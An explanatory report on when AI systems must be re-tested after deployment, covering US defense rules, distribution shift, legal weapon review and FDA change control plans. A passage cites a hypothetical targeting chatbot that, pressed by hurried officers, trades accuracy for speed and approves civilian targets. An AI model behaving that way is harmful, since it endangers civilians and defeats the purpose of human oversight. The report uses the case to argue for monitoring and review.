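# Re-testing and reviewing AI systems after deployment

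## Why does one test before release not settle whether an AI system is safe to use?

Re-testing after deployment means evaluating an AI system again once people have started to use it. It matters to armed forces that use software to pick out vehicles in drone footage, hospitals that use programs to read medical scans, and AI companies that provide the general-purpose models behind chatbots. All of them also test before release. Such a test measures how many right answers the system gave on particular inputs on particular days. That result stays true, but it is an inference that the system will do about as well for the people who go on to use it. The inference holds only if the testers missed nothing important and the system, its users and their surroundings stay close to those in the test.

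### The basic terms

Suppose an army buys a vehicle detector, a program that searches aerial images and flags the vehicles it classes as military so an analyst can look more closely. This example illustrates each term that testers use.

A system's *intended use* is the task, users, setting and conditions its developers designed and tested it for. For the detector, that might be helping trained analysts find military vehicles on open roads, in daylight, from a drone at a certain height.

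*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written specification. If the contract requires a detector to find 90% of the military vehicles in an agreed set of images, testers run it on those images and count how many it finds. *Validation* means checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A detector that meets the 90% figure passes verification, but it fails validation if its alerts reach analysts too late to act on.

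The *tested conditions* are the inputs, environments and uses that the test evidence covers. If every test image showed dry ground in summer, snow is outside the tested conditions, even if the system is sold for year-round use.

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, that alters a system's performance. The inputs change, for example, when winter turns the roads white. If an army starts moving troops in civilian pickup trucks, the images look the same as before, but the correct answer for some of them is now "military".

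A *regression test* is a repeated test that checks whether a change has broken something that worked before. For example, after an update meant to improve the detector's handling of tanks, testers run the old truck images again and compare the new answers with the old ones. This takes little effort and is useful, but it cannot show how well the detector works in conditions missing from the old images, such as snow.

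The word "validation" can cause confusion because machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean something much narrower than validation. In the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, a validation dataset is the data that developers use to tune a model while they are still building it. A developer who reports that a model "performed well in validation" may therefore have shown nothing about how well it works for its eventual users.

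### Why old test results are fragile when a system has learned from data

Programmers write conventional software as explicit rules, which a tester can read. Some AI works this way too, and according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), standard software testing is enough for it. A machine learning model instead develops its own procedure as developers show it many examples and correct its wrong outputs. That procedure consists of numerical parameters, hundreds of millions of them in some computer-vision models, and most have no straightforward meaning. Engineers can't tell from the parameters how a vehicle detector will respond to a camouflaged truck at dusk, so they have to test it.

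Testers cannot try every condition, so they test a sample. They might run the detector on images from 1,000 metres and 2,000 metres and, if it does well at both heights, assume it does well at 1,500. Statisticians have a discipline for this, called design of experiments, which chooses a few test points to represent the whole range. The method assumes that performance varies smoothly between those points. That assumption is often false for learned models, and the Department of Defense guidebook warns that such methods tend to overestimate how predictable these systems are.

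Physical systems also have abrupt changes in behaviour, but engineers usually know where to expect them. An aircraft's behaviour, for example, changes sharply near the speed of sound. For most machine learning, according to the guidebook, no theory can predict where such changes will occur. Poor performance can also appear in scattered patches throughout the operating range, not just at its edges. The guidebook recommends measuring typical and worst-case performance separately, with testers actively looking for failures between the planned test points. This helps, but finding no further failures does not prove that there are none.

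AI systems can also fail on inputs that would not confuse a person. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper on the law of armed conflict, mentions an experiment in which researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a tabby cat. Image classifiers labelled it an elephant, though people still saw a cat. A tester who lists difficult cases by asking what would confuse a person will miss cases like this one.

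The other weakness is that AI systems depend on their training data. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, notes that machine-learning models rely on training and test data having the same distribution, or roughly the same mix of scenes and objects, and that seasons and weather disrupt this on real roads. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distributions of the training data and the data in use. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on vehicle detectors fairly directly in a US Army-funded project, *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*. They trained four common types of detector on aerial images of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on images of Utah at the same resolution. The detectors scored between 53 and 63 on a standard 100-point scale that rewards finding more vehicles and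 raising fewer false alarms. Detectors of the same types trained on Utah images scored at least 25.7 points higher on the same test.

Utah has sandy, rocky ground and a good number of off-road vehicles, while the New Zealand images mostly show town cars on orderly road networks. Because the two places differ in several ways at once, the comparison does not show which difference caused the drop in performance. More generally, *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that existing collections of aerial test images do not allow a systematic diagnosis of such failures. An army that moves a detector to a new region can thus expect some loss in performance without knowing which feature of the region will cause it.

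In *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod Detection* (2026), software that finds flowers and pods on cowpea plants handled new plant varieties better than a new year or site. It scored 74.6 out of 100 on varieties it had never seen in familiar conditions, about 65 in a different year, and as low as 51.7 at a different site.

Learned systems differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose when conditions change. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared detectors for landmines lying on the surface, and every detector lost accuracy on data unlike its training data. Some designs with high scores on familiar data lost a lot of accuracy, while others kept most of it. A change of conditions therefore does not show that a system has become unsafe, but it does make its safety uncertain, and the original score is a poor guide to how worried people should be.

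### One detector in two places

A detector can become much less useful in a new place even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose the hypothetical detector finds 90% of the military vehicles in view and wrongly flags 2.5% of the civilian ones. Testers measured both rates carefully, and neither changes wherever the army takes the detector. In the first area, near a front line, 20% of the vehicles on the road are military, while in the second, a town well behind it, 2% are.

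| Out of 10,000 vehicles | First area | Second area |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 2,000 | 200 |
| Military vehicles flagged (90%) | 1,800 | 180 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged (2.5%) | 200 | 245 |
| All alerts | 2,000 | 425 |
| Alerts that are correct | 90% | 42% |
| Vehicles classed correctly overall | 96% | 97% |

A detector's *precision* is the share of its alerts that are correct. In the first area, the detector correctly flags 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 of all vehicles and wrongly flags 0.025 × 0.80 = 0.02, so its precision is 0.18 / 0.20, or 90%. In the second area, it correctly flags 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 and wrongly flags 0.025 × 0.98 = 0.0245, so its precision is 0.018 / 0.0425, or about 42%. The software has not changed, but an analyst who learned near the front that nine in ten alerts are correct now receives more wrong alerts than correct ones.

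The *base rate*, the share of vehicles that are military, changed. Military vehicles are so rare in the town that wrong flags outnumber correct ones, even though the system detects most military vehicles and wrongly flags only a small share of civilian ones. To bring precision back to 90% there, the developers would have to cut the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 2.5% to about 0.2%.

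The overall accuracy in the last row of the table can mislead. This is the share of all vehicles that the detector classes correctly, and it rises slightly in the second area because most vehicles there are civilian and the detector rarely flags them. A commander who watched only that number would conclude that the move had gone well. Verification would not reveal the problem either, since the detector meets a specification of "finds 90%, wrongly flags at most 2.5%" in both places. Only validation in the town, with the mix of traffic that analysts there face, would reveal it. The Department of Defense guidebook accounts for this by requiring representative data to match the mission environment in the distribution of labels as well as in the features of the images.

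Real measurements show the same effect, mixed with ordinary poor performance. Fang and colleagues also tested BLIP2, a general-purpose image-captioning model, and counted an image as flagged if its caption contained the word "car". Of the images BLIP2 flagged, 13.73% contained cars in the New Zealand set and 7.18% in the Utah set, although the model found about half of the Utah images with cars. Fewer than 1% of the Utah images contain a vehicle. If the model saw that same mix, wrongly flagging about one in twenty empty images would be enough to lower precision to that level. Fang and colleagues call the model's high accuracy scores deceptive because of the imbalance between images with and without cars.

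The hypothetical case is optimistic in holding the two error rates fixed. Results from the New Zealand detectors suggest that moving a system would usually worsen its error rates as well as change the base rate.

### Three reasons to test again

The most obvious reason to repeat an evaluation is that the system has changed. Developers retrain the model, fit a new camera, or compress the software to run on a smaller computer. Even a modest update to a learned system is a reason for concern, because retraining can change behavior beyond what the developers meant to change. The Department of Defense manual states that the same training data can produce different models on different training runs. A regression test is the natural first check after an update. Some systems also continue to learn while in use, so there may be no single moment when the update happened.

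A system can also stay the same while its surroundings or use change. The detector's surroundings changed when it moved from the front to the town, and they can also change with the seasons, new vehicle types, or an enemy who adapts. Its users or purpose can change too. If the army starts to let the detector cue a weapon directly, with no analyst in between, false alarms that were merely annoying become dangerous.

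An AI system can also produce results that its tests did not predict even when nobody has changed anything. Kwik argues that most rules for repeating a review overlook such cases because they require a new review only after a modification. He calls the missing category an "epistemic transformation", in which the facts stay the same but people's knowledge of them changes. He gives two invented cases. In one, autonomous drones kill several civilians over a month because the local clothing patterns, seen from a certain angle, trigger an error. The testers had checked regional dress, but not from that angle. In the other, officers under pressure write urgent-sounding requests to a chatbot that helps them analyse targets, and the model then puts speed ahead of accuracy. It approves civilian targets, which astonishes its own engineers.

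The chatbot case is less clear-cut than Kwik suggests. Hurried officers wrote differently from calm testers, and one could fairly call that a use outside the tested conditions. But no one knew beforehand that the tone of a request was a condition worth recording, so in practice only the bad results could have revealed that it mattered. Both cases are also hypothetical. They show that such failures are conceivable, but not how common they are.

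An unexpected failure is a stronger reason to re-test an AI model than a rocket, because every copy of the model carries the same flaw and will repeat it whenever the same circumstances return. When a rocket malfunctions in freak weather, an army treats it as an accident and does not reassess its rockets. Kwik concedes that this is the default, and it is a reasonable objection to re-testing after every surprise. In the drone case, however, several platoons met the same error, and each could have dismissed its own incident as a one-off.

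The three reasons often occur together, and the people using the system may not know at first which one they are dealing with. If military traffic slowly thins out around the front-line road, the base rate falls without anyone deciding to change anything. The analysts see only that a larger share of their alerts are wrong. They could blame bad luck, a hidden fault or last month's update, and they need statistics to tell a real change from bad luck. The Department of Defense manual covers all three reasons, with provisions on deliberate model updates, drift and unexpected outcomes in operation.

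Analysts can notice a divergence only if someone has written down what the tests predicted and someone checks alerts against what was really on the road. The analysts at the front could have had a rule such as "if fewer than eight in ten checked alerts are correct over a month, the test team evaluates the detector again". The condition in that rule is a *re-test trigger*, a change or observation, named in advance, that obliges someone to evaluate the system again.

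## Which changes force a military AI system back into testing?

A single unit could write a rule like the analysts', with its threshold of eight correct alerts in ten. The US Department of Defense also has department-wide rules, and two public documents contain the main ones on AI. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that find, track or attack targets with some independence from an operator. Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers realistic trials of many kinds of AI-enabled system, whether or not they are weapons.

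Under the directive, a large change to a weapon can end its approval, and senior officials must then decide again whether the armed forces may field it. A smaller change leaves the approval in place, but the weapon's owner must still test the weapon.

### When a weapon loses its approval

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once switched on, an *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets on its own, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this approval, as are some autonomous ones, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or ship.

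Suppose the officials have approved an autonomous drone that hunts military trucks. Their approval does not carry over to a modified version if one of five things differs substantially:

- the system's algorithms, as when developers replace the model that recognises trucks with one of a different design;
- its intended missions, as when a drone meant for attacks on supply convoys starts to guard a border;
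- its intended operational environments, as when the army sends it from open desert into towns;
- its intended targets, as when air-defence radars join trucks on the list;
- the countermeasures that its owners expect from the enemy, as when trucks start to travel under patterned nets, with decoys among them.

The difference must also take the drone outside the scope of what the officials approved, so the wording of the first approval matters a great deal. A move from the desert into a town may need no new decision if they approved attacks on "military vehicles on land", but it does if they wrote "military trucks in open desert". The directive gives no measure of "substantially", such as a certain fall in accuracy. The military service that owns the weapon makes the first judgement. It can choose whether to ask a working group of officials if a new review is necessary.

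The five conditions cover changes in a weapon, its use and its surroundings, but not bad results from a weapon that nobody has changed. Kwik quotes this clause as one of the more comprehensive of its kind, but it would not have required re-testing the drones in his hypothetical case, whose software was faulty from the start.

### Operating states and the moves between them

The requirement to run new tests is broader than the requirement to seek a new approval. It also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, and it covers any change made after initial operational testing, the main realistic trial of a new weapon. Testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features and identify any new operating states. They must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

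An *operating state* is one or more variables that reflect the system's status. A *state transition matrix* is a table of which states the system can reach from each state. Suppose the vehicle detector is now on an armed drone with four operating states: searching a road, tracking one vehicle, requesting its operator's permission to fire, and attacking.

| From | To search | To track | To ask the operator | To attack |
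|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | No |
| Track | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Ask the operator | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Attack | Yes | No | No | – |

Each row shows which states the drone can move to next. While it is tracking a vehicle, for example, it can return to searching or ask the operator, but it cannot attack. In total, the drone can make six of the twelve possible moves. The only move into "attack" starts from "ask the operator", so no route leads to an attack without a person's permission.

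Suppose the enemy keeps jamming the radio link, so the developers release an update that lets the drone go straight from tracking to attacking when it cannot reach its operator. One "No" in the table becomes "Yes". The drone can now kill without permission, which makes it an autonomous weapon, so it needs senior approval as well as new tests. A tester who examined the four states separately would find them all unchanged, because the detector still finds the same vehicles and the weapon still hits what it aims at.

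The Department of Defense directive requires additional tests tailored to each new or revised operating state. A change to the matrix "may require" operational testing of the whole system, presumably because a new transition lets the system go through its states in sequences that no earlier test included. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the department's realistic trials, decides whether that testing is needed. Adding a state also adds a row and a column to the matrix, so a new infrared search mode would need its own tests and could also lead to a test of the whole drone.

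This scheme suits operating modes that engineers have designed, but it shows less about learned models. If developers retrain the detector, the drone keeps the same four states and open moves, though it may now mistake buses for missile launchers. Testers can treat "search" as a revised state, and they have a general duty to test any change, but they cannot tell from the matrix what has changed. Drift happens without an update that would prompt a test.

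### Monitoring and the waiver for urgent need

To catch drift, the directive requires the service that owns a weapon to provide for monitoring that identifies when a change in the design or the operational environment requires more testing. If the weapon goes through senior review, the officials must also verify before fielding that someone is watching for changes in the environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. Such changes would include a new camera, an unfamiliar type of vehicle on the road, or a decision to act on the detector's alerts without having an analyst check them first.

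Commanders in the field must also use a weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval. They need the senior approval before they modify an exempt weapon, or use it differently, in a way that would take it outside the exemption. A commander who wanted the jamming update for a semi-autonomous drone would therefore need that approval before the developers installed it.

The directive does not specify how often the monitoring data should be reviewed or which readings should trigger new tests. It tasks the operational test office with setting standards for data collection after fielding. The senior officials must also see a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in use. Each correction is itself a change, so the system must then be tested again.

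In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the requirement for senior review. As the text is written, the waiver does not lift the requirements for testing and monitoring, which are in a different section, or for legal review of the weapon. The text sets no expiry date for a waiver, so a weapon that enters service in an emergency could stay in service without senior review.

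### The criteria in Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense manual comes closer to re-test triggers in the strict sense, because it requires the programme manager, the official who runs a system's purchase and upkeep, to name them in advance. The manager's plan for the years after fielding must include the criteria that will trigger new operational tests and new performance reports.

The written test strategy must list the measures that testers will have to re-evaluate as the system and the threat evolve. The manual's examples are new sensors, new data and new data feeds. The strategy must also include a plan for monitoring changes in design or environment that may call for more testing. The detailed test plans must state when and how often developers train the models, which regression tests follow, and how changes in performance relate to earlier results. Evaluators must consider the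 effects of compressing a model or converting it for different hardware.

Once the system is in use, the test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift promptly, and they must document unexpected outcomes. They must also support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version if the system performs poorly. With a learned system, a commander who can restore last month's model within an hour has a safe option while testers work out what went wrong with the new one, provided the old one still suits the conditions.

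A manager could meet the requirement to name criteria by naming poor ones. "Test again after each major software release" would not have triggered a retest when the army moved the vehicle detector from the front line to the town, whereas "Test again if the share of military vehicles on the road halves" would have. The manual requires neither. Managers also have budgets and delivery dates to meet, and every extra trigger could disrupt both. The main outside check is the operational test office, which reviews and approves the test documents of programmes on its oversight list. Testers must also withhold an independent test set and the programme must supply model cards, which limits how far a developer can influence the evidence or the user's understanding of it.

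### Systems that neither text covers

The directive does not apply to non-weapon systems, unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the correct answers. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces new text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Some systems therefore fall under neither document.

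| System | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone with a detector trained on labelled images | Covered | Covered |
| Armed drone that learned its manoeuvres by reinforcement learning | Covered | Excluded |
| Vehicle detector on an analyst's computer | Probably excluded | Covered |
| Language model that suggests targets to an officer | Probably excluded | Excluded |

The word "probably" is needed because it is unclear where a weapon system ends. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to point out possible targets to an operator or to rank selected targets, so it covers the detector on the armed drone. The same detector on an office computer, analysing footage from an unarmed aircraft, is much harder to call part of a weapon, even if its alert leads to a strike an hour later.

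A language model that helps officers choose targets may thus fall outside both texts. Kwik's chatbot, which prioritized speed over accuracy when hurried officers wrote to it, is one such system. The general instruction on operational testing, to which the manual adds detail, would still apply, and commanders remain bound by the law of war whatever software they use. But the system would lack what matters most after release: criteria for new tests, a monitoring plan and the detection of drift.

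The manual excludes these techniques until test procedures for them mature, which is reasonable because a premature procedure could give false assurance. The armed forces have not waited, though. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, and its chief AI officer described them as a network of AI agents. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, adds that the AI company Anthropic provides tools on the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran.

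A presidential memorandum of the same month may narrow the gap. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it calls for standard methods of testing, evaluation, verification and validation for high-security AI systems. Companies may also change the models they sell to an army. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that, under the memorandum, agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no commercial entity can "materially modify" a system. These clauses seem intended mainly to control suppliers, but they should also prevent a model from changing without a decision by the people who would have to re-test it.

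### Legal review of new weapons

Lawyers, like testers, have to decide which changes require a new review, because a legal opinion on a weapon also depends on how people expect it to behave. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party, in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

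States often review a weapon only once, shortly before adopting it. Many lawyers read the article more broadly and want a review at each important decision during development. On both readings, adoption is the last stage the article mentions, and Kwik concedes that it can hardly be read as requiring further reviews once a system is in service.

Some states have committed to reviewing modified weapons. Kwik cites Australia, which reviews adaptations and modifications of existing weapons, and the United Kingdom, which in 2016 described a new review after any change in a system's use or capability. The US directive likewise requires legal review when a service intends to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Commentators disagree about what counts as a modification when the weapon is software. A new warhead is an obvious change, but the parameters of a model that keeps learning in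 the field change slightly every day. Some commentators conclude that the legal review of such a system becomes invalid as soon as anyone uses it. Kwik thinks this concern is overstated because a change in individual parameters does not fundamentally alter how a model behaves, though he accepts that it is unclear when many small changes add up to a new weapon.

Lawyers also disagree on whether a *decision-support system*, software that informs or recommends a decision which a person then makes, is a "means or method of warfare". One argument is that it is no more a weapon than a map is, since a person still decides whom to attack. The opposing argument is that, unlike a map, the software can suggest specific people or buildings to attack, and a systematic error in its recommendations can lead to unlawful attacks just as a faulty guidance system can. Kwik assumes for his analysis that the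 duty covers such software and does not try to settle the question. A state that takes the opposite view can skip the Article 36 review for software that recommends targets, which leaves no earlier review to reopen when the software changes.

Kwik's paper, published by the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes *iterative review*. The lawyers would treat every approval as provisional, a reasonable belief based on the information available. After the weapon enters service, they would collect data from deployments without waiting for complaints and revise the approval as soon as the data called for it. Drug regulators and software companies already work roughly this way. For the drones, he expects the lawyers would keep the approval but forbid flights in regions where people wear the clothing that triggers the error. For the chatbot, he thinks it reasonable to withdraw the approval altogether,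 since a model that can infer urgency from a message may also react to other moods.

One objection to provisional approval is that it fields weapons whose lawfulness nobody has guaranteed. Kwik replies that many lawyers already judge a weapon by its normal expected use at the time of the review, so they don't require certainty either. Cost is a harder problem, because states would need continuous monitoring and staff to act on it, and many of them do little reviewing even before adoption. Kwik suggests that states could require manufacturers to build the monitoring into their products. He also admits that the process is slow. An institution would probably need longer than the month in which the drones in his hypothetical killed civilians, so commanders would have to act on their own in the meantime.

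He recommends iterative review but does not claim that the law already requires it. Existing practice comes fairly close, at least in its written rules. Belgian rules that he quotes provide for a new assessment if relevant information emerges after the lawyers have completed theirs. He reads them as applying to a weapon still in development, but a broader reading would also cover new information from the battlefield, even if the weapon had not changed.

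### British rules and the Political Declaration

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), is wider in scope than the American directive. It applies to AI throughout the ministry, so it can cover an AI targeting adviser even though the adviser is not a weapon. It treats assurance as work that continues throughout a system's life.

The US government launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have since endorsed it. The declaration also counts decision-support systems as military AI capabilities. Its signatories say states should test such capabilities rigorously within well-defined uses and across their entire life cycles. For systems that learn or update continuously, states should check, for example by monitoring, that critical safety features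 have not degraded.

The last point is close to the directive's rule on changes after initial testing. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it has no equivalent of the five conditions or the operating states. An endorsing state could comply by testing once a year or once an hour. The American texts are more precise about what should trigger retesting, but those rules cover fewer systems.

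### Does repeated review cost lives?

Officers who object to repeated review have a strong case in a war where both sides adapt within weeks. If the enemy repaints its trucks and the detector stops finding them, soldiers are in danger until someone installs a better model. A month of testing would protect them from faults in the new model, but they would spend that month using an old one that they know does not work.

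The Pentagon adopted a version of this argument for defences against drones. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on approvals for such systems. Under the memo, as described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. Officials who refuse a request must give a signed explanation. If officials have not answered a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues.

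The memo also restricts repeat reviews. Once a service has checked a weapon's safety in one configuration and for one use case, it may not do so again "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the department's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Much of this is compatible with careful re-testing. The Navy would waste effort by repeating a review that the Army finished last month on an identical device, and the exception for material changes allows for a re-test trigger.

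Read literally, the wording would forbid the services to repeat the safety review in a case like that of Kwik's drones, where only people's knowledge of the system has changed. The list also omits location, unless officials treat a new place as a new use case. Approvers must also use another service's test results to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat. But the same enemy drone can look very different over a desert airfield and over a city, and the vehicle detectors that moved from New Zealand to Utah show how much accuracy a system can lose in a new place. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November, so the first announcement may not match the final text on every point.

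A better answer to the objection is to fit the size of the test to the size of the change. The directive already provides for "appropriate and tailored" tests, preferably automated. Developers who keep a library of test images can run a regression test on a retrained detector in hours. If the detector passes, the commander could use it for a fixed period, with an analyst checking every alert, while testers try it on the repainted trucks from more angles and in more kinds of weather. If it starts to fail, the unit goes back to the old version. Interim approvals like those in Hegseth's memo suit this arrangement well, as long as they actually expire.

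Some changes need more than a quick test. The update that let the drone attack without its operator would pass a regression test on images, because it changed nothing that the test measures. Urgent need might still justify deploying the update, but a senior official should make that decision knowingly, using the waiver that the directive provides for this purpose.

### The American rules in late 2026

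The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review of it every year. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide, and nobody outside the government can be sure that the five conditions will stay in the directive.

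A commentary in Small Wars Journal suggested that the update might relax the requirements on human judgment for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Those definitions matter for re-testing because they determine which weapons need senior approval, and therefore which weapons can lose it.

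In April the Pentagon revised its principles for choosing targets, and the new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", NDTV reported. The revision also expands the guidance on civilian harm, and it came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice follows the new doctrine, some systems will change in the same way as the drone in the table, from needing an operator's approval to acting while an operator monitors them. Under the 2023 definitions, that could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

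Much of this process depends on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. It sets standards for testing changed weapons and for collecting data after fielding, decides when a new state or a changed matrix requires more tests, and approves plans for the programmes it oversees. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. Unless the office has grown since, it has to supervise more AI systems, updated more often, with far fewer people. Many of the directive's duties apply "as directed by" this office, so a staff shortage could reduce re-testing without any change to the rules.

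New organisations may take over some of the testing. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a plan to set up a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, with a new way of buying autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests, but it was uncertain whether the provision would become law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The same article describes an existing task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Testers who work beside users learn about problems sooner, but they also answer to commanders who want the system in the field, a conflict of interest that an independent test office exists to avoid.

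In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the armed forces buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. These results could supply the evidence from use that the older rules lack, depending on what the leaders count as performance. A drone can destroy many tanks and still make a rare error about civilians that the scoring leaves out. By 2 December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

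Software rules have changed too. An instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software", in effect since 8 September 2026, encourages developers to write code with the help of AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that they must treat such code as unverified and put it through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to safety or security, and teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. These are good rules for code, because a reviewer could spot the line that lets the drone attack without its operator, and the record would help testers trace a fault to the update that introduced it. But a retrained detector can run on the same code with different parameters, and reading that code won't show how the detector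 now behaves.

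## When do medical, vehicle and EU product rules require a new assessment?

Hospitals and carmakers also install retrained models, so their regulators must decide which updates need a new assessment. Patients could wait months for a correction that the manufacturer had ready in a day if every update needed a full review. But without any further reviews, the original approval could soon apply to a version that is no longer in use. US medical device law, the European Union's AI Act and a United Nations regulation on vehicle software all distinguish routine updates from changes that need a new assessment, but they define those changes differently.

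### When a US medical device needs a new submission

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell an AI-enabled medical device in the United States. Nearly all of these devices reach the market through *510(k) clearance*, for which the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a prospective trial on people, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Some high-risk devices need *premarket approval*, which requires stronger evidence.

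The manufacturer of a cleared device must file a new submission before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The rule is stricter for approved devices, which need a new submission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. In both cases the manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether a change needs a submission, and it must document any change it decides is too small to need one.

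Retraining a model can easily cross this threshold, so a company that wanted to retrain every few months faced a new submission each time. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes future changes in advance, FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explained how this works, and the current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three-part structure.

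The first part lists the specific changes, and FDA wants this list to be short. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing it, with pass marks the manufacturer sets beforehand. The third is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from additional scanners, and improving results for one group within the original patient population. The device's intended use must stay the same. FDA will also consider plans for updates that the software makes automatically and for versions that differ between hospitals. A planned change must still pass its tests, but the manufacturer can then release it without waiting for FDA.

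### An update inside a plan and one outside it

The FDA illustrates the scheme with hypothetical devices. One is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart activity and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the device's plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the retrained model still detects instability about as well as the original.

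FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original software detects 92% of episodes and the plan tolerates a loss of up to three percentage points, which sets a floor of 89%. The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 recorded episodes it has never seen. False alarms fall from five per patient per day to three, a clear improvement, and the model detects 915 episodes, or 91.5%. Allowing for chance variation between samples, the true rate probably lies between 89.8% and 93.2%, which is entirely above the floor. The update passes, so the manufacturer revises the labelling, tells the hospitals what has changed, files the records and releases the new version.

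Whether the update passes depends partly on the size of the test. If the manufacturer had used only 200 episodes and the model had detected 183 of them, the score would still be 91.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 87.6%. The update would fail because the manufacturer would not have shown that the model was good enough.

In FDA's example, the manufacturer always compares the new version with the original device, which prevents a gradual decline. If it compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose three points and bring detection down to 77% while passing every test. The law similarly requires a company that claims equivalence with a device that has a plan to compare its product with the version FDA authorised before any planned changes. The company can use a changed version only after FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

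If a retrained model could also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wanted to advertise this, FDA would require a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Nurses might act on a prediction while the patient is still stable, so a wrong prediction could cause harm that the original alarm could not.

FDA's second example is software that helps primary-care staff assess skin lesions from photographs. The manufacturer's plan covers additional phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, so it can add two new smartphones once they pass the tests. The plan does not cover a thermal camera or a version for patients to use at home. The home version is excluded even if the underlying model is the same, because use by patients brings risks that the plan did not address.

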